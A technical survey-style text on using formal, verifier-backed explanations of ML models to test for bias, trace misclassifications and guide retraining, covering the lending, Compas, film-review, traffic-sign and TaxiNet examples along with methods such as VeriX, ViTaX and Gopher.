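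Changing one protected feature at a time can miss a bias that involves several. Another of their models admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades but failed the exam, and he is male and from a rich hometown. The explanations for his admission are {grades, male} and {grades, hometown}. The model still admits Bob if an auditor changes only his sex or only his hometown, but rejects him if both change.

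### Is one clean explanation enough?

The woman in the last row of the lender's table might object to the verdict "unbiased". The lender can say that it would also have rejected a man with no credit record and no job. She can reply that {A, P} is an explanation too, so the lender would have rejected her even with a job. In *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues discuss a similar case and define two standards. A prediction is existentially fair if at least one of its explanations avoids protected features, which amounts to Darwiche and Hirth's "unbiased". It is universally fair if all of its explanations do.

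The woman's complaint seems right about the model but wrong about her own rejection. The 2020 paper proves that a model is free of bias exactly when all its predictions are universally fair. Checking universal fairness may be harder for one prediction than for all of them. To check the whole model, a solver looks for two inputs that differ only in protected features but get different predictions, whereas to check one prediction, it has to consider every possible explanation. In practice, the best response to her complaint is therefore to test the whole model.

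### Forbidding protected words

A program that finds only some of the explanations can give the wrong verdict on bias. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples is the model "(X and Z) or (Y and not Z)", with all three features at 1. The abductive explanations are {X, Z} and {X, Y}, but some algorithms miss {X, Y} because adding "X and Y" to the formula would not change its output. If Z is protected, an auditor who sees only {X, Z} will wrongly conclude that the decision is biased. Changing Z to 0 would leave the decision the same, because "Y and not Z" would then be true.

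Listing every explanation is often impractical, since their number can grow exponentially. Darwiche and Hirth avoid the list by first translating the classifier into logic, as Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed in 2018. Their program then uses the translation to derive a circuit that represents all the explanations at once, and it can check the decision for bias in time proportional to the circuit's size.

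For neural networks that classify text, La Malfa and colleagues instead search for an optimal robust explanation under an exclude constraint, which forbids protected words. If no robust explanation satisfies the constraint, the decision is biased. Their program enforces the constraint by giving each protected word a larger penalty than all the unprotected words together, then finding the robust explanation with the lowest total penalty. If that explanation still contains a protected word, every robust explanation does.

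To prove that this works, let U be all the unprotected words in the text.

- If the decision is biased, some input in the perturbation set agrees with the text on U but gets a different prediction. It also agrees with the text on every subset of U, so it is a counterexample to every explanation without protected words.
- If no explanation without protected words is robust, then U itself is not robust. So there is a counterexample that agrees with the text on U. It can differ only in protected words, which makes the decision biased.

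The second half of the proof also shows that a yes-or-no answer needs only one verifier call on U, without the search. This call is an ordinary robustness check in which only the protected words, usually a small part of the text, may vary.

The explanation adds the reason. If the call succeeds, searching within U gives a short list of unprotected words that are enough for the decision. If it fails, the counterexample shows one change that alters the prediction. An explanation computed without the constraint then shows which other words the model combines with the protected ones.

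### Names in film reviews

La Malfa and colleagues tested this on film reviews, treating proper names as protected. Their network takes ten words as input and has an accuracy of 0.80. One text was "Austin Powers in Goldmember has the right stuff for silly", and the other was the beginning of a review of *Frida* that names the actor Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor. The perturbation set let each free word move within the box around its 27 nearest words in the first text and its 375 nearest in the second. Neither text had a robust explanation that excluded the names.

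The paper's appendix has a third case, "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", with a small ε-ball as the perturbation set. The optimal explanation contains seven of the ten words, including "Derrida", which can't be excluded.

These examples show that the test can find bias in a trained network, but they provide almost no evidence of how common such bias is. La Malfa and colleagues picked them as illustrations and don't report how many reviews passed the test. The network is also unusually likely to depend on names because its input contains so little else. About half of the ten words it receives from the *Frida* review are names.

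The setting of 375 words raises another doubt. The researchers trained their embeddings on the sentiment task, which tends to group words by sentiment, and a box around that many words might reach parts of the space where words carry a different sentiment from the name's. A counterexample there would show that some word in this position could change the prediction, but not necessarily another director's name. The verdict's dependence on the size of the perturbation set is also a wider problem with the guarantee. A developer who cares about names could instead run the model with a few hundred other names in the same place. This needs no verifier, though it proves nothing about names outside the list.

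### Tests on credit and criminal-justice data

The 2020 fairness paper contains a much larger experiment. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, with 50 trees per class, on four datasets that fairness researchers often use:

- Compas contains criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. Researchers know it for the racial bias of the risk-scoring program of the same name.
- Adult contains US census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year.
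- German contains loan applicants, whom the model classifies as good or bad credit risks.
- Ricci contains firefighters who took a promotion exam that led to a US Supreme Court case.

They trained ten models per dataset, each time leaving out a different tenth of the data, and tested every model separately for each protected feature. Each test was one call to an SMT solver, which looked for two inputs that differ only in protected features and get different predictions.

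To show that a whole model is biased, the solver needs to consider only pairs of people who differ in a single protected feature. This is enough even though two features had to change in Bob's case, because if we change them one at a time, the prediction must flip at one of the steps. Here it flips between a woman from a rich hometown and an otherwise identical woman from elsewhere, so that pair shows the model is biased even though neither of them is Bob.

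| Dataset | Rows | Protected features | Tests | Models that passed | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 6,172 | Five racial categories, sex | 60 | 2 | 0.56 | 3.37 |
| Adult | 14,113 | Race, sex | 20 | 0 | 12.22 | 63.77 |
| German | 1,000 | Sex, age | 20 | 0 | 87.08 | 1,062.32 |
| Ricci | 118 | Race | 10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Of the 110 tests, 108 found bias. The two exceptions were Compas models that didn't use the racial category "Other". The high count is weak evidence of serious bias, because the models weren't trained to ignore the protected features and a single pair of inputs is enough for a model to fail. That pair may describe people who couldn't exist, and the test doesn't measure how many real people the bias affects. The more useful result is that the solver gave a definite answer every time, usually within seconds or minutes.

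Ignatiev and colleagues also tested the datasets for bias. They call a dataset biased if it contains rows that agree on every unprotected feature but differ in both the protected features and the outcome. Compas and Adult are biased in this sense, so any model that fits them perfectly must be biased too. German and Ricci are not, but all the models trained on them still failed the bias test.

Their toy example, five records of whether a student enjoyed a hike, shows how this can happen. Two standard programs built a decision tree that uses only gender. The rule "sunny and no classes" fits the data equally well, so the training method introduced a dependence on gender that the data didn't require.

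The clean result for the German data is weak evidence, though. After conversion to yes-or-no features, this dataset has 1,073 features but only 1,000 rows, so probably very few applicants match on every unprotected feature. The paper describes an extreme case in which a bank's records include account numbers that count as unprotected, so no two clients match and the data test can't find any bias.

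More recent work has extended such tests to neural networks, mostly on a small scale. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses the deletion method to explain why a single-layer network rated one person a good credit risk. The network uses a simplified version of the German data with ten yes-or-no features, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't measure bias. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes Fairify, a tool that either certifies that a neural network treats individuals fairly or returns a counterexample. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) uses Fairify to prove that its networks are fair before training, but tests the trained networks only empirically.

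### Bias that LIME and SHAP can miss

Auditors often look for bias with heuristic explainers such as LIME and SHAP, by checking whether a protected feature ranks high. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built biased classifiers that could hide their bias from both tools. The tools generate altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data, so a classifier can learn to recognize them. It then applies a harmless rule to these inputs and a discriminatory one to real people. Most of the outputs the tool analyzes come from the harmless rule, so it reports the features that rule uses.

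*SHLIME* (2025), a follow-up, reproduces the earlier results on how often LIME and SHAP ranked each feature in the top three for the COMPAS data. Rankings like these can be wrong without any sign of an error.

The trick should not work against a verifier that searches the whole input space, because that space includes realistic inputs as well as artificial ones. If two realistic inputs differ only in race and get different decisions, the verifier can find them. But a company that wants to hide a bias can refuse to hand over the complete model, including the part that recognizes artificial inputs, and allow only queries, so that an auditor has to rely on sampling again.

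### Discrimination through a proxy

Suppose a lender removes race from its model but approves only applicants from certain postcodes, and most people in the rejected postcodes belong to one ethnic group. Race is no longer an input, so changing it can't alter the prediction. If race is the only protected feature, every decision passes the test.

The method's main weakness is that it can miss bias that arises through unprotected features. Its criterion is a version of fairness through unawareness, which requires that a model not use protected features. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) objects that a model can often deduce protected features from others, and points to discrimination under officially race-blind practices in education, housing, credit and criminal justice. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023) likewise says that unawareness prevents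 direct bias but not indirect bias.

The easiest fix is to protect the proxy as well. Darwiche and Hirth list zip codes as an example of a protected feature, and they note that a feature may become protected only after someone has designed the classifier. If postcode were protected, the test would catch this lender. But the auditor has to suspect the postcode first, and almost every feature in a loan application is somewhat related to race, sex or age, so protecting them all would leave the model almost nothing to use.

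Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, consider using a causal graph to protect every feature that a protected feature influences, directly or indirectly. Being on maternity leave would then count as protected because it depends on sex. Employment would not, at least if the graph shows no influence of sex on employment. Experts in each field would still have to agree on the graph and on which influences are acceptable, and Cooper and Bousdira leave that judgment to them.

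The main proposal is to include known constraints between features in the definition of an explanation. In one example, a company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave, except for part-time employees who took it both before and after the birth. The rule doesn't mention sex, but the exception applies only to women, because at this company women who give birth must take both kinds of leave and part-time men can't take both.

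The simple test finds no bias here. To show that refusing a part-time woman who took both kinds of leave is biased, it would have to compare her with a part-time man who took both, but the company's rules exclude that combination.

Cooper and Bousdira instead compare how many possible employees each explanation covers. One explanation for the refusal, "part-time, with leave before and after the birth", doesn't mention sex. Another, "part-time and female", covers all the same employees and also part-time women who took no leave. They discard any explanation when another covers all the same employees and more. This leaves only "part-time and female", so they count the decision as unfair.

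Ignoring constraints can also create false alarms. Suppose "male" and "female" are separate yes-or-no features, and a model gives a bonus to men who reached their goals and to women who reached their goals. If "male" is changed to no for a man who reached his goals, and "female" is left at no, the features describe a person who is neither, and the model refuses the bonus. The simple test would report bias, even though the bonus depends only on the goals if everyone is exactly one of the two, as the paper assumes. The formula behind the 110 tests contains no such constraints, so some of the failures may have come from combinations of features that the constraints would rule out.

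Even with constraints, one fair explanation may not be enough to show that a decision is unbiased. In another example from the paper, an adoption agency approves a couple only if both partners are the same race as the child. The protected feature is whether the partners are the same race as each other. Every decision has an explanation without this feature, but no mixed-race couple can adopt. Requiring all explanations to be fair would reveal this bias. But that standard can be impossible to meet. If an unprotected feature always has the same value as a protected one, any explanation that uses the unprotected feature can be changed to use the protected one instead.

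The constraint-based approach has two practical limits. The first is that checking for a fair explanation under the new definition appears to be computationally much harder than the simple test, which needs only one solver call even when there are constraints. Cooper and Bousdira report no experiments. If no constraint connects protected and unprotected features, the definitions agree and the simple test is enough. The second limit, which matters more for the lender, is that the constraints have to be strict and known in advance. A postcode is only correlated with race, and if even one person from another group can live there, there is no strict constraint to use.

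### Why group measures can disagree

Group fairness measures deal with correlations directly, because they compare outcomes across groups. One of the best known is statistical parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines it to mean that the people who receive a given decision must have the same demographics as the whole population.

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from one racial group live in the postcodes the lender approves, but only 20 of 100 from another do. The approval rates are then 80% and 20%, a large violation of parity, even though every decision passes the bias test with race as the protected feature.

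A lender can also satisfy parity between the sexes while every decision it makes is biased. If it approves men with even application numbers and women with odd ones, it will approve about half of each group, but changing only an applicant's sex will always reverse the decision. Group measures don't detect this kind of harm because they don't depend on which members of a group get which decision.

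Dwork and colleagues propose a condition between these two extremes. A model should treat similar people similarly, but someone has to define similarity for the task, and it is hard to agree on a definition. The bias test is a special case in which two people count as similar only if all their unprotected features match. A broader definition could treat two applicants with the same finances as similar wherever they live, and the postcode rule would then fail the condition.

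Formal methods can also check group measures. The framework in *Justicia* verifies several of them for a trained model, given the distribution of the data. An auditor could use it to find the gap between 80% and 20%, but would need to know how many people from each group live in each postcode, which the test for biased decisions does not require.

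## How can it help trace a model's mistakes?

When a model gets an input wrong, a robust explanation helps a developer narrow down which part of the input led to the error. If a few features are enough to guarantee the wrong prediction, no permitted change to the rest of the input would have corrected it, so the fault lies in how the model treats those features. A contrastive explanation adds a smallest change that would have altered the output.

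### A newt classified as a reptile

The animal model with one tree per class makes a mistake simple enough to trace by hand. A newt is an amphibian with a backbone, four legs and a tail, but no feathers, milk, fins or venom. Because of the tail, the model gives amphibian a score of −0.0547. Reptile gets −0.0445, and no other class gets more than −0.0537, so the model predicts reptile.

This prediction has only one abductive explanation: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, four legs and a tail. It reduces 17 features to six and proves that the lack of venom didn't cause the mistake. But five of the six conditions only rule out birds, mammals, invertebrates, fish and bugs, which is correct.

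The contrastive explanations are more useful here. Each of the six features is a contrastive explanation by itself, since changing any one of them changes the prediction. Most of these changes lead to another wrong class. For example, the model would classify a newt with feathers as a bird. Only removing the tail leads to the correct class, because the amphibian score then rises to 0.0079. In this model, a tail evidently counts against the amphibian class, which works for frogs and toads but not for newts.

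If a model has only two classes, every contrastive explanation of a mistake leads to the correct class. With more classes, the developer has to pick out the explanations that lead to the correct class.

A mistake can have several abductive explanations, so if a developer changes how the model treats only one of them, the prediction may still be wrong because of another. The search for an optimal robust explanation normally stops after finding one, so it can miss the others.

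### Two misread texts

La Malfa and colleagues used their explanations to examine two misclassified texts. The first is the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", which a network with an accuracy of 0.82 classified as negative. The network takes 25 words as input and is fully connected, meaning every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. In the perturbation set, each free word could move within the box around its eight nearest words.

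The researchers concluded from the explanation that the network had treated "not" as a sign of a negative review instead of recognizing "not" and "dreadful" as a double negation.

The second text is a tweet, "Morning!! Beautiful isn't it! What you got planned for today?", which a similar network with an accuracy of 0.74 also classified as negative. The word "isn't" probably caused the mistake, although here it is only part of a tag question and doesn't negate anything. La Malfa and colleagues attribute both mistakes to oversensitivity to polarized words, which usually signal one sentiment. They say this oversensitivity is the usual cause of mistakes in sentiment analysis.

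A developer can test this diagnosis on new texts. If the first network treats every "not" as negative, it should also fail on "not bad at all" and "not a dull moment". If it gets those right, the problem is narrower and may involve the phrase "not nearly as".

A word missing from an explanation is harder to interpret. Suppose the explanation for the review contained "not" but left out "dreadful". The box lets "dreadful" change only into something close to its eight nearest neighbors, which are probably negative words too, such as "awful". The proof would therefore show only that the network makes the same mistake with any of these words, not that it ignores "dreadful". The developer would still learn about a family of misjudged reviews instead of one.

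A convolutional network with an accuracy of 0.89 classifies the "dreadful" review correctly. Such networks process neighboring words together, which might help with "not nearly as dreadful", but the paper doesn't test whether this is the reason.

These two cases show that the method can produce a plausible diagnosis, but not how often it does. The researchers chose 40 texts from each of three datasets, half positive and half negative, and deliberately included double negations and other texts that models tend to get wrong. They didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone find or fix a fault faster.

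### Words that should not matter

An explanation can also point to a weakness when the prediction is correct. For example, a network might correctly label a review as positive but depend on the word "film", which may have little to do with the sentiment. La Malfa and colleagues compared explanations from several networks and found that better networks tended to rely on words that fit the sentiment. Some explanations from weaker networks contained seemingly irrelevant words, such as "film" and "and".

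| Texts | Networks compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Fully connected, with 25, 50 and 100 input words | 0.70, 0.77, 0.81 |
| Tweets | Fully connected, with 25 and 50 input words | 0.77, 0.77 |
| Short film reviews | Fully connected and convolutional | 0.88, 0.89 |
| Tweets | Fully connected and convolutional | 0.77, 0.77 |

The networks' accuracies only weakly support the idea that explanations reveal a network's quality. In three of the four comparisons, the accuracies are equal or almost equal, so they can't account for the different explanations. In the first comparison, the more accurate networks also receive more of the review, so they have more sentiment words to use. The paper shows only a handful of texts for each comparison.

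An odd word may also be in the explanation because of the perturbation set. Since the embeddings group words by sentiment, the neighbors of a neutral word like "film" may include mildly positive or negative ones. If the counterexample that keeps "film" in the explanation effectively replaces it with "masterpiece", the changed prediction may be correct.

For the same network, the explanations also get longer as the perturbation set grows. In a test with ε-balls, the average length was 5 words at ε = 0.01, 5.5 at 0.05 and 7.5 at 0.1. Before treating "film" as a fault, a developer should therefore look at the counterexample and check which real words lie closest to the changed embeddings. If those words would also change a human reader's verdict, the network's behavior is not a mistake.

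### Which pixels an image network uses

A network that classifies traffic signs might have learned to use the trees or sky behind them. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computed explanations for a convolutional network trained on photographs of German signs. The explanations were mostly within the signs. They covered the arrow on a "keep right" sign and the number 50 on a speed limit sign. On "road work" and "no passing" signs, which have irregular dark shapes on a white background, the explanations were in the white area.

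This is reassuring only for small changes. In their measurements on traffic signs, Wu and colleagues let each free pixel change by 0.5%. A proof over that range doesn't rule out that a completely different background would change the prediction.

For handwritten digits, the explanations included many background pixels. These pixels are relevant because the absence of ink is also evidence. For example, a network needs the blank area on the left of a "2" to distinguish it from a "0", which has a stroke there.

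The program also saves the counterexample for every pixel it keeps, so the developer can see which other class the network predicted. For one handwritten "1", Wu and colleagues marked the pixels whose counterexamples the network classified as 8, 5 or 2. If a network often confuses 1 and 8, the developer could start by looking at the pixels whose counterexamples were classified as 8.

These counterexamples are not necessarily contrastive explanations, because each can change any number of freed pixels along with the kept one. The verifier also returns only one counterexample per pixel, and another might have changed the model's prediction to a different digit.

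A developer can see how much an explanation depends on the perturbation set by recomputing the explanation with sets of different sizes. For an image of a "0", Wu and colleagues reduced the permitted change from 100% to 5% and colored each pixel by the level at which it became irrelevant. The pixels still relevant at 5% roughly traced the digit. At 1%, every pixel was irrelevant, so the explanation was empty.

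### An aircraft on the taxiway

The same paper applies the method to TaxiNet, a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the taxiway's centerline so that a controller can steer it back. The input comes from a camera on the right wing. A program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the rest to a grayscale image of 27 by 54 pixels.

The output is a distance in meters instead of a class, so the definition of a robust explanation needs a small change. If x is the original image and x′ agrees with it on the explanation, the verifier has to prove that

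|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. The other pixels could change by up to 5%.

The explanations mostly followed the centerline and the more distant edge line. In some images they also covered an area at the bottom middle with no line. Wu and colleagues think the network uses this area to check whether the centerline is there. That would match the role of the empty background in the digits.

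The network makes no serious mistake on any of the six images shown. Its estimates are off by 2 to 20 centimeters, at distances of about 1.6 to 5 meters. The explanations suggest that the network uses sensible parts of the image when it works, but they don't explain a failure.

The paper also claims that modest changes, such as different brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing. The proof does not establish this, because it applies only while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a change in the weather would alter them too. A change in brightness is most worrying in those pixels, because the program kept them when it could not prove they were safe to change.

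### Is a long explanation a warning sign?

The size of an explanation may help a developer find mistakes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced VeriX+ in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They report that explanation size is a useful indicator of both incorrect predictions and inputs unlike the training data.

If an input is close to the boundary between two classes, small changes to a few pixels can alter the prediction, so the program has to keep more pixels fixed. Uncertain predictions should therefore tend to have longer explanations, and they are also more likely to be wrong, so a long explanation may be a sign of a mistake. But a network can also be wrong about an input far from any boundary, and the explanation for such a confident mistake could be short. Most networks also give a confidence score with almost no extra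 computation, so the explanation's length would have to provide information that this score doesn't.

Developers can compare the lengths of explanations only if they compute them in the same way. The order in which pixels are checked and the choice of verifier both make a large difference. In the original VeriX tests, explanations for digits averaged 181 pixels with a verifier that searches exhaustively and 331 with a faster one that sometimes returns no answer. So an explanation may be long because the verifier failed to find a proof, not because the network is uncertain.

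### Asking about one particular confusion

Some mistakes matter more than others. If a car's network mistakes a stop sign for "no passing", the car may behave oddly, but if it mistakes it for a speed limit of 60 km/h, the car may drive into traffic. An ordinary robust explanation has to exclude every other class, so the class the network most easily switches to can determine most of the explanation, even if that mistake is harmless.

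Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user choose the alternative. Their program, ViTaX, works as follows:

1. The user names the class to compare with, such as "60 km/h".
2. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects that class's score.
3. It uses binary search to find the longest stretch from the top of the ranking that can change by up to ε while the verifier still proves that the current class scores higher than the alternative.

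The result reverses an ordinary robust explanation, because the highlighted pixels may change while all the others stay fixed. It guarantees, for example, that changing the highlighted pixels won't make the network score "60 km/h" higher than "stop". The guarantee covers only the named alternative, so the network could still predict a third class.

When comparing a "straight ahead" sign with "turn left" or "turn right", the program highlighted the side of the arrow's shaft where the new arrowhead would have to appear. When comparing a handwritten "4" with "9", it highlighted the gap at the top that would have to close. Explanations like these, which rule out only one other class, are easier to interpret than one that has to rule out all the other classes at once.

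The next table compares ViTaX with VeriX on 100 correctly classified images per dataset.

| Images | ViTaX, pixels | ViTaX, seconds | VeriX, pixels | VeriX, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 121 | 12 | 472 | 700 |
| Traffic signs | 31 | 47 | 765 | 1,536 |

The speedup is useful, though part of it comes from proving less. The pixel counts aren't comparable, because one program lets its pixels vary and the other holds them fixed. Wang and colleagues count a small set of pixels as an advantage, but they explain that their program returns a small or empty set when the prediction is fragile. An average of 31 pixels could therefore mean that the explanations are focused, that the network's predictions are fragile, or both.

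In another test, the highlighted pixels stayed fixed while the rest of the image changed to material from the alternative class. The traffic-sign network avoided the alternative class in only 70% of the trials, so the highlighted pixels are often not enough to guarantee the prediction.

For larger networks, with up to about 694,000 parameters, the program took around a minute per digit. But it used a verification method from work on probabilistic robustness, so its guarantees for these networks are probably statistical.

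To investigate a mistake, a developer could start from the wrong prediction and name the correct class as the alternative. The calculation would be the same. However, the main tests include only correct predictions, so they don't measure how well this works. Wang and colleagues say that studies with domain experts are still needed.

Someone also has to recognize that the 31 pixels beside the shaft are where an arrowhead would go. An explanation made of human-level concepts, such as "no arrowhead on the left", would remove this step. But a verifier would need a mathematical definition of an arrowhead, which would probably have to come from another trained model. A mistake in that model could look like a mistake in the network being investigated.

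### Mistakes that start several steps earlier

A robot or vehicle makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what its sensors measure next, so a collision may result from something that happened much earlier. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends abductive explanations to such sequences. Each explanation is a set of input values, possibly from several steps, that guarantees the whole series of actions.

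Their smallest example uses a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1. The inputs are (1, 1, 1) in the first step and (1, 0, 1) in the second. The network chooses the same action, c₁, both times.

- Taken by itself, each step has the explanation "the third input is 1". Combining the two gives an explanation with two conditions.
- In this system, the third input never changes from one step to the next. If it is 1 in the first step, it must also be 1 in the second.
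- The condition on the second step is therefore unnecessary. Fixing the third input in the first step guarantees both actions.

The contrastive explanation consists of the third input in both steps. This input must stay the same across the steps, so it can't be changed only in the second. If the second action were a mistake, an engineer who examined only that step might suspect a momentary sensor fault, even though the value had been there from the start.

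The researchers also explained the behavior of small networks trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. One agent crossed a grid with obstacles in eight steps, receiving eight inputs at each step, or 64 in all. Five of these inputs were enough to guarantee the entire path. They were some of its location readings from the first step and one sensor reading from the sixth. An engineer investigating why the agent took this route could start with those two steps instead of all eight.

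Taking the links between steps into account made explanations much shorter. Explaining each step separately gave an average of 34 values per path. Going through the steps in order and using the system's rules reduced this to 18, and both methods took about one second. The shortest possible explanations averaged 7 values, and the best method took 39 seconds to find them.

The guarantee depends on the rules that describe how one step leads to the next. These rules are exact for a grid, but if a real robot's wheels slip, it may end up in a position the rules don't allow. The engineer's proof would still be valid, but for a different system from the one that crashed.

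### From the reason to the cause

Even a correct explanation shows only what the output depends on, and several different faults can produce the same explanation. Suppose "isn't" is enough for the model to classify the tweet as negative. Perhaps most of the training tweets with "isn't" were complaints, or the embedding places "isn't" too close to "not", or the later layers fail to combine "isn't" with "it". Fixing the first fault would require different training data, the second a different embedding, and the third a different network.

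To tell them apart, the developer has to trace the fault to the training data by other methods or examine the network's internal computation. Bassan and colleagues' work explains only the role of the network's inputs, but they say it could be extended to the hidden layers between input and output.

The newt was an easy case because anyone can read the whole model in a table. Its contrastive explanation leads to the tree that tests for a tail, but doesn't show whether the model has that tree because the training data contained too few newts or because a single test can't be enough to recognize an amphibian.

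## How can a finding be used to correct and monitor a model?

An explanation can prove that a decision depends on a protected feature, but the dependence remains until someone changes the model. For example, the small lending model from the bias test approves applicants with a good credit record (A), and men (P) with a steady job (B), so it rejects a woman who has a steady job but no good credit record. The developer can remove the protected feature, change the training data, or retrain the model with a penalty for using that feature.

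### Taking the feature away

If the developer feeds the model the same value of P for every applicant, no decision can depend on the applicant's sex. This holds for every input and needs no verifier. If P is fixed at 1, the rule becomes "A or B", and the woman gets her loan. If P is fixed at 0, the rule becomes "A", and the men who have only a job lose theirs. Both versions pass the bias test, so the choice between them has to rest on other grounds, such as which applicants repay.

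Removing a feature from a trained model can also make it less accurate. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements from breast cancer data, so that a network could use either kind to tell two classes apart. Its average test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test data. Retraining without the feature avoids this mismatch between training and test data, though the new model may rely more on proxies for the feature, such as postcodes.

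Texts and images often have no single column to delete. A director's name can appear anywhere in a film review, so the developer would need another program to find the names and replace them with a placeholder. The model would still depend on any name that program missed.

### Tracing the bias to the training data

Taking P away doesn't explain why the model learned to use it. Gopher, a program that Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, looks for the part of the training data that causes a bias. By default it measures bias as the gap between two groups' rates of favorable predictions. For a subset S of the training data,

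responsibility(S) = (gap before − gap after removing S and retraining) / gap before.

A responsibility of 0.5 means the gap would shrink by half. Gopher divides the responsibility by the share of the data that S covers, so small subsets with a large effect rank highest.

The program describes each subset by conditions such as "female and at least 45 years old". It works as follows:

1. It starts with single conditions and discards those that cover too few rows, in these tests under 5%.
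2. It joins the remaining conditions into longer ones, and keeps a longer one only if its responsibility is higher than that of both parts.
3. It ranks the results and skips any that overlap too much with a higher-ranked one.

Retraining the model for every subset would take too long, so Gopher estimates how the model's parameters would shift if the rows in a subset were given zero weight. This is typically over a hundred times faster than retraining.

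On the German credit data, with age as the protected feature, the search took 18 seconds. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training data, and deleting them reduced the gap by 55.2%. Men of the same age who had repaid all their loans made up another 6.25% of the data, and deleting them reduced the gap by 35.8%. Most of the people in these subsets had the label "low risk", which taught the model to favor older applicants.

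Gopher can also look for ways to edit the rows instead of deleting them. Changing the women in the first subset to men under 45 reduced the gap by 42%. The edited rows would describe people who don't exist, so the result is more useful as a clue about which features matter than as a repair.

A developer who knows where to look may find an error in the data. The Adult census data records household income for married people, and more of the married people are men. A model trained on this data will therefore associate men with high incomes. The developer can fix this by getting individual incomes, which is better than deleting people's records.

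However, Gopher's ranking doesn't point directly to this error. Removing all married people, about 47% of the data, eliminates almost all the bias, but this subset isn't in Gopher's top three. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to a low score. By their formula, though, the subset should score about 2 (almost 1 divided by 0.47), while the top-ranked subset for a neural network scores only 1.5. Gopher may have missed the most important subset because it ranks subsets by their estimated effects, and these estimates are less accurate for large subsets. The estimates were also far too low for the neural network, even though it had only ten hidden units.

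Changing the data doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore the protected feature. Deleting the older women leaves almost half the gap, and even a gap of zero would allow biased individual decisions. The boosted trees in the 2020 fairness tests depended on protected features even when the data didn't require it. Gopher also doesn't directly limit the loss of accuracy, but only favors small deletions on the assumption that they do less damage.

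### Training a model to ignore a feature

Ross and colleagues' own remedy was to leave the feature in the data and penalize its use. For every training example, someone marks the features that should not matter. Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ × (the sum of the squared gradients for the marked features),

plus a standard term that keeps the model's parameters small. The gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as a feature changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

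One test used handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images but 55% accurate on the test images. With the squares marked, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level for digits without squares. On the iris and cancer data, the penalty made accuracy almost the same with and without the iris measurements.

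A small gradient at the training examples doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. Suppose the lender's score includes the term 3P² − 2P³. Its gradient is 6P − 6P², which is zero at P = 0 and P = 1. Every real applicant has one of these two values, so the penalty is zero, but the term still adds one point to every man's score.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, therefore penalize the effect of actual changes. Their method minimizes

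prediction error + α × (the largest error when the marked features change by up to κ).

For the lender, κ = 1 would include changing an applicant's sex. For most networks, the largest error is too hard to find exactly. One version of the method uses an adversarial attack, which may miss the worst change. Another calculates a range guaranteed to contain every possible output, but Heo and colleagues recommend it only for networks with fewer than four layers.

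Changes to the marked features are also harder to cover when many features are marked, for example half the pixels of an image. Combining this method with the older gradient penalty gave the best results.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) returns to gradients. It penalizes the largest gradient within a set distance of each training example when only the marked features change. This would catch the lender's extra term, whose gradient is 1.5 halfway between P = 0 and P = 1. One version calculates an upper bound on the gradient. A small enough bound proves that changing the marked features within that distance barely affects the output.

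The table compares these methods on two sets of photographs. In the plant images, networks had learned to recognize diseased leaves partly from the background. In the skin images, half of the harmless lesions had a colored patch next to them, so networks used the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Each figure is the percentage of correct predictions in the group of images where the network was least accurate.

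| Images and year of the experiment | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Gradient penalty and guaranteed ranges | Upper bound on nearby gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, 2023 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 80.1 | not tested |
| Plants, 2025 | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 |
| Skin, 2023 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 65.2 | not tested |
| Skin, 2025 | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

The improvement over ordinary training is large. The newest method is clearly ahead only on the plant data, because its results on skin lesions varied by about nine points between runs. A version that samples random changes did better on skin lesions, with 78.2%, but it does not prove that the explanations are robust.

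Ghitu and colleagues also tested film reviews with an artificial clue added. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 0.1% with ordinary training to 83% with the version that uses attacks. They give no results for the guaranteed version on this task. Their methods worked when only 20% of the training examples were marked, which helps because marking pixels or words by hand is slow.

None of these experiments used a protected feature such as race or sex, so it's uncertain how much the methods would reduce bias in lending. Even the versions with guarantees cover only inputs near the training examples. Training also minimizes errors in addition to the penalty, so it can produce a network that makes fewer errors but still incurs some of the penalty. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) shows photographs of birds for which networks still used the wrong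 part of the image after such training.

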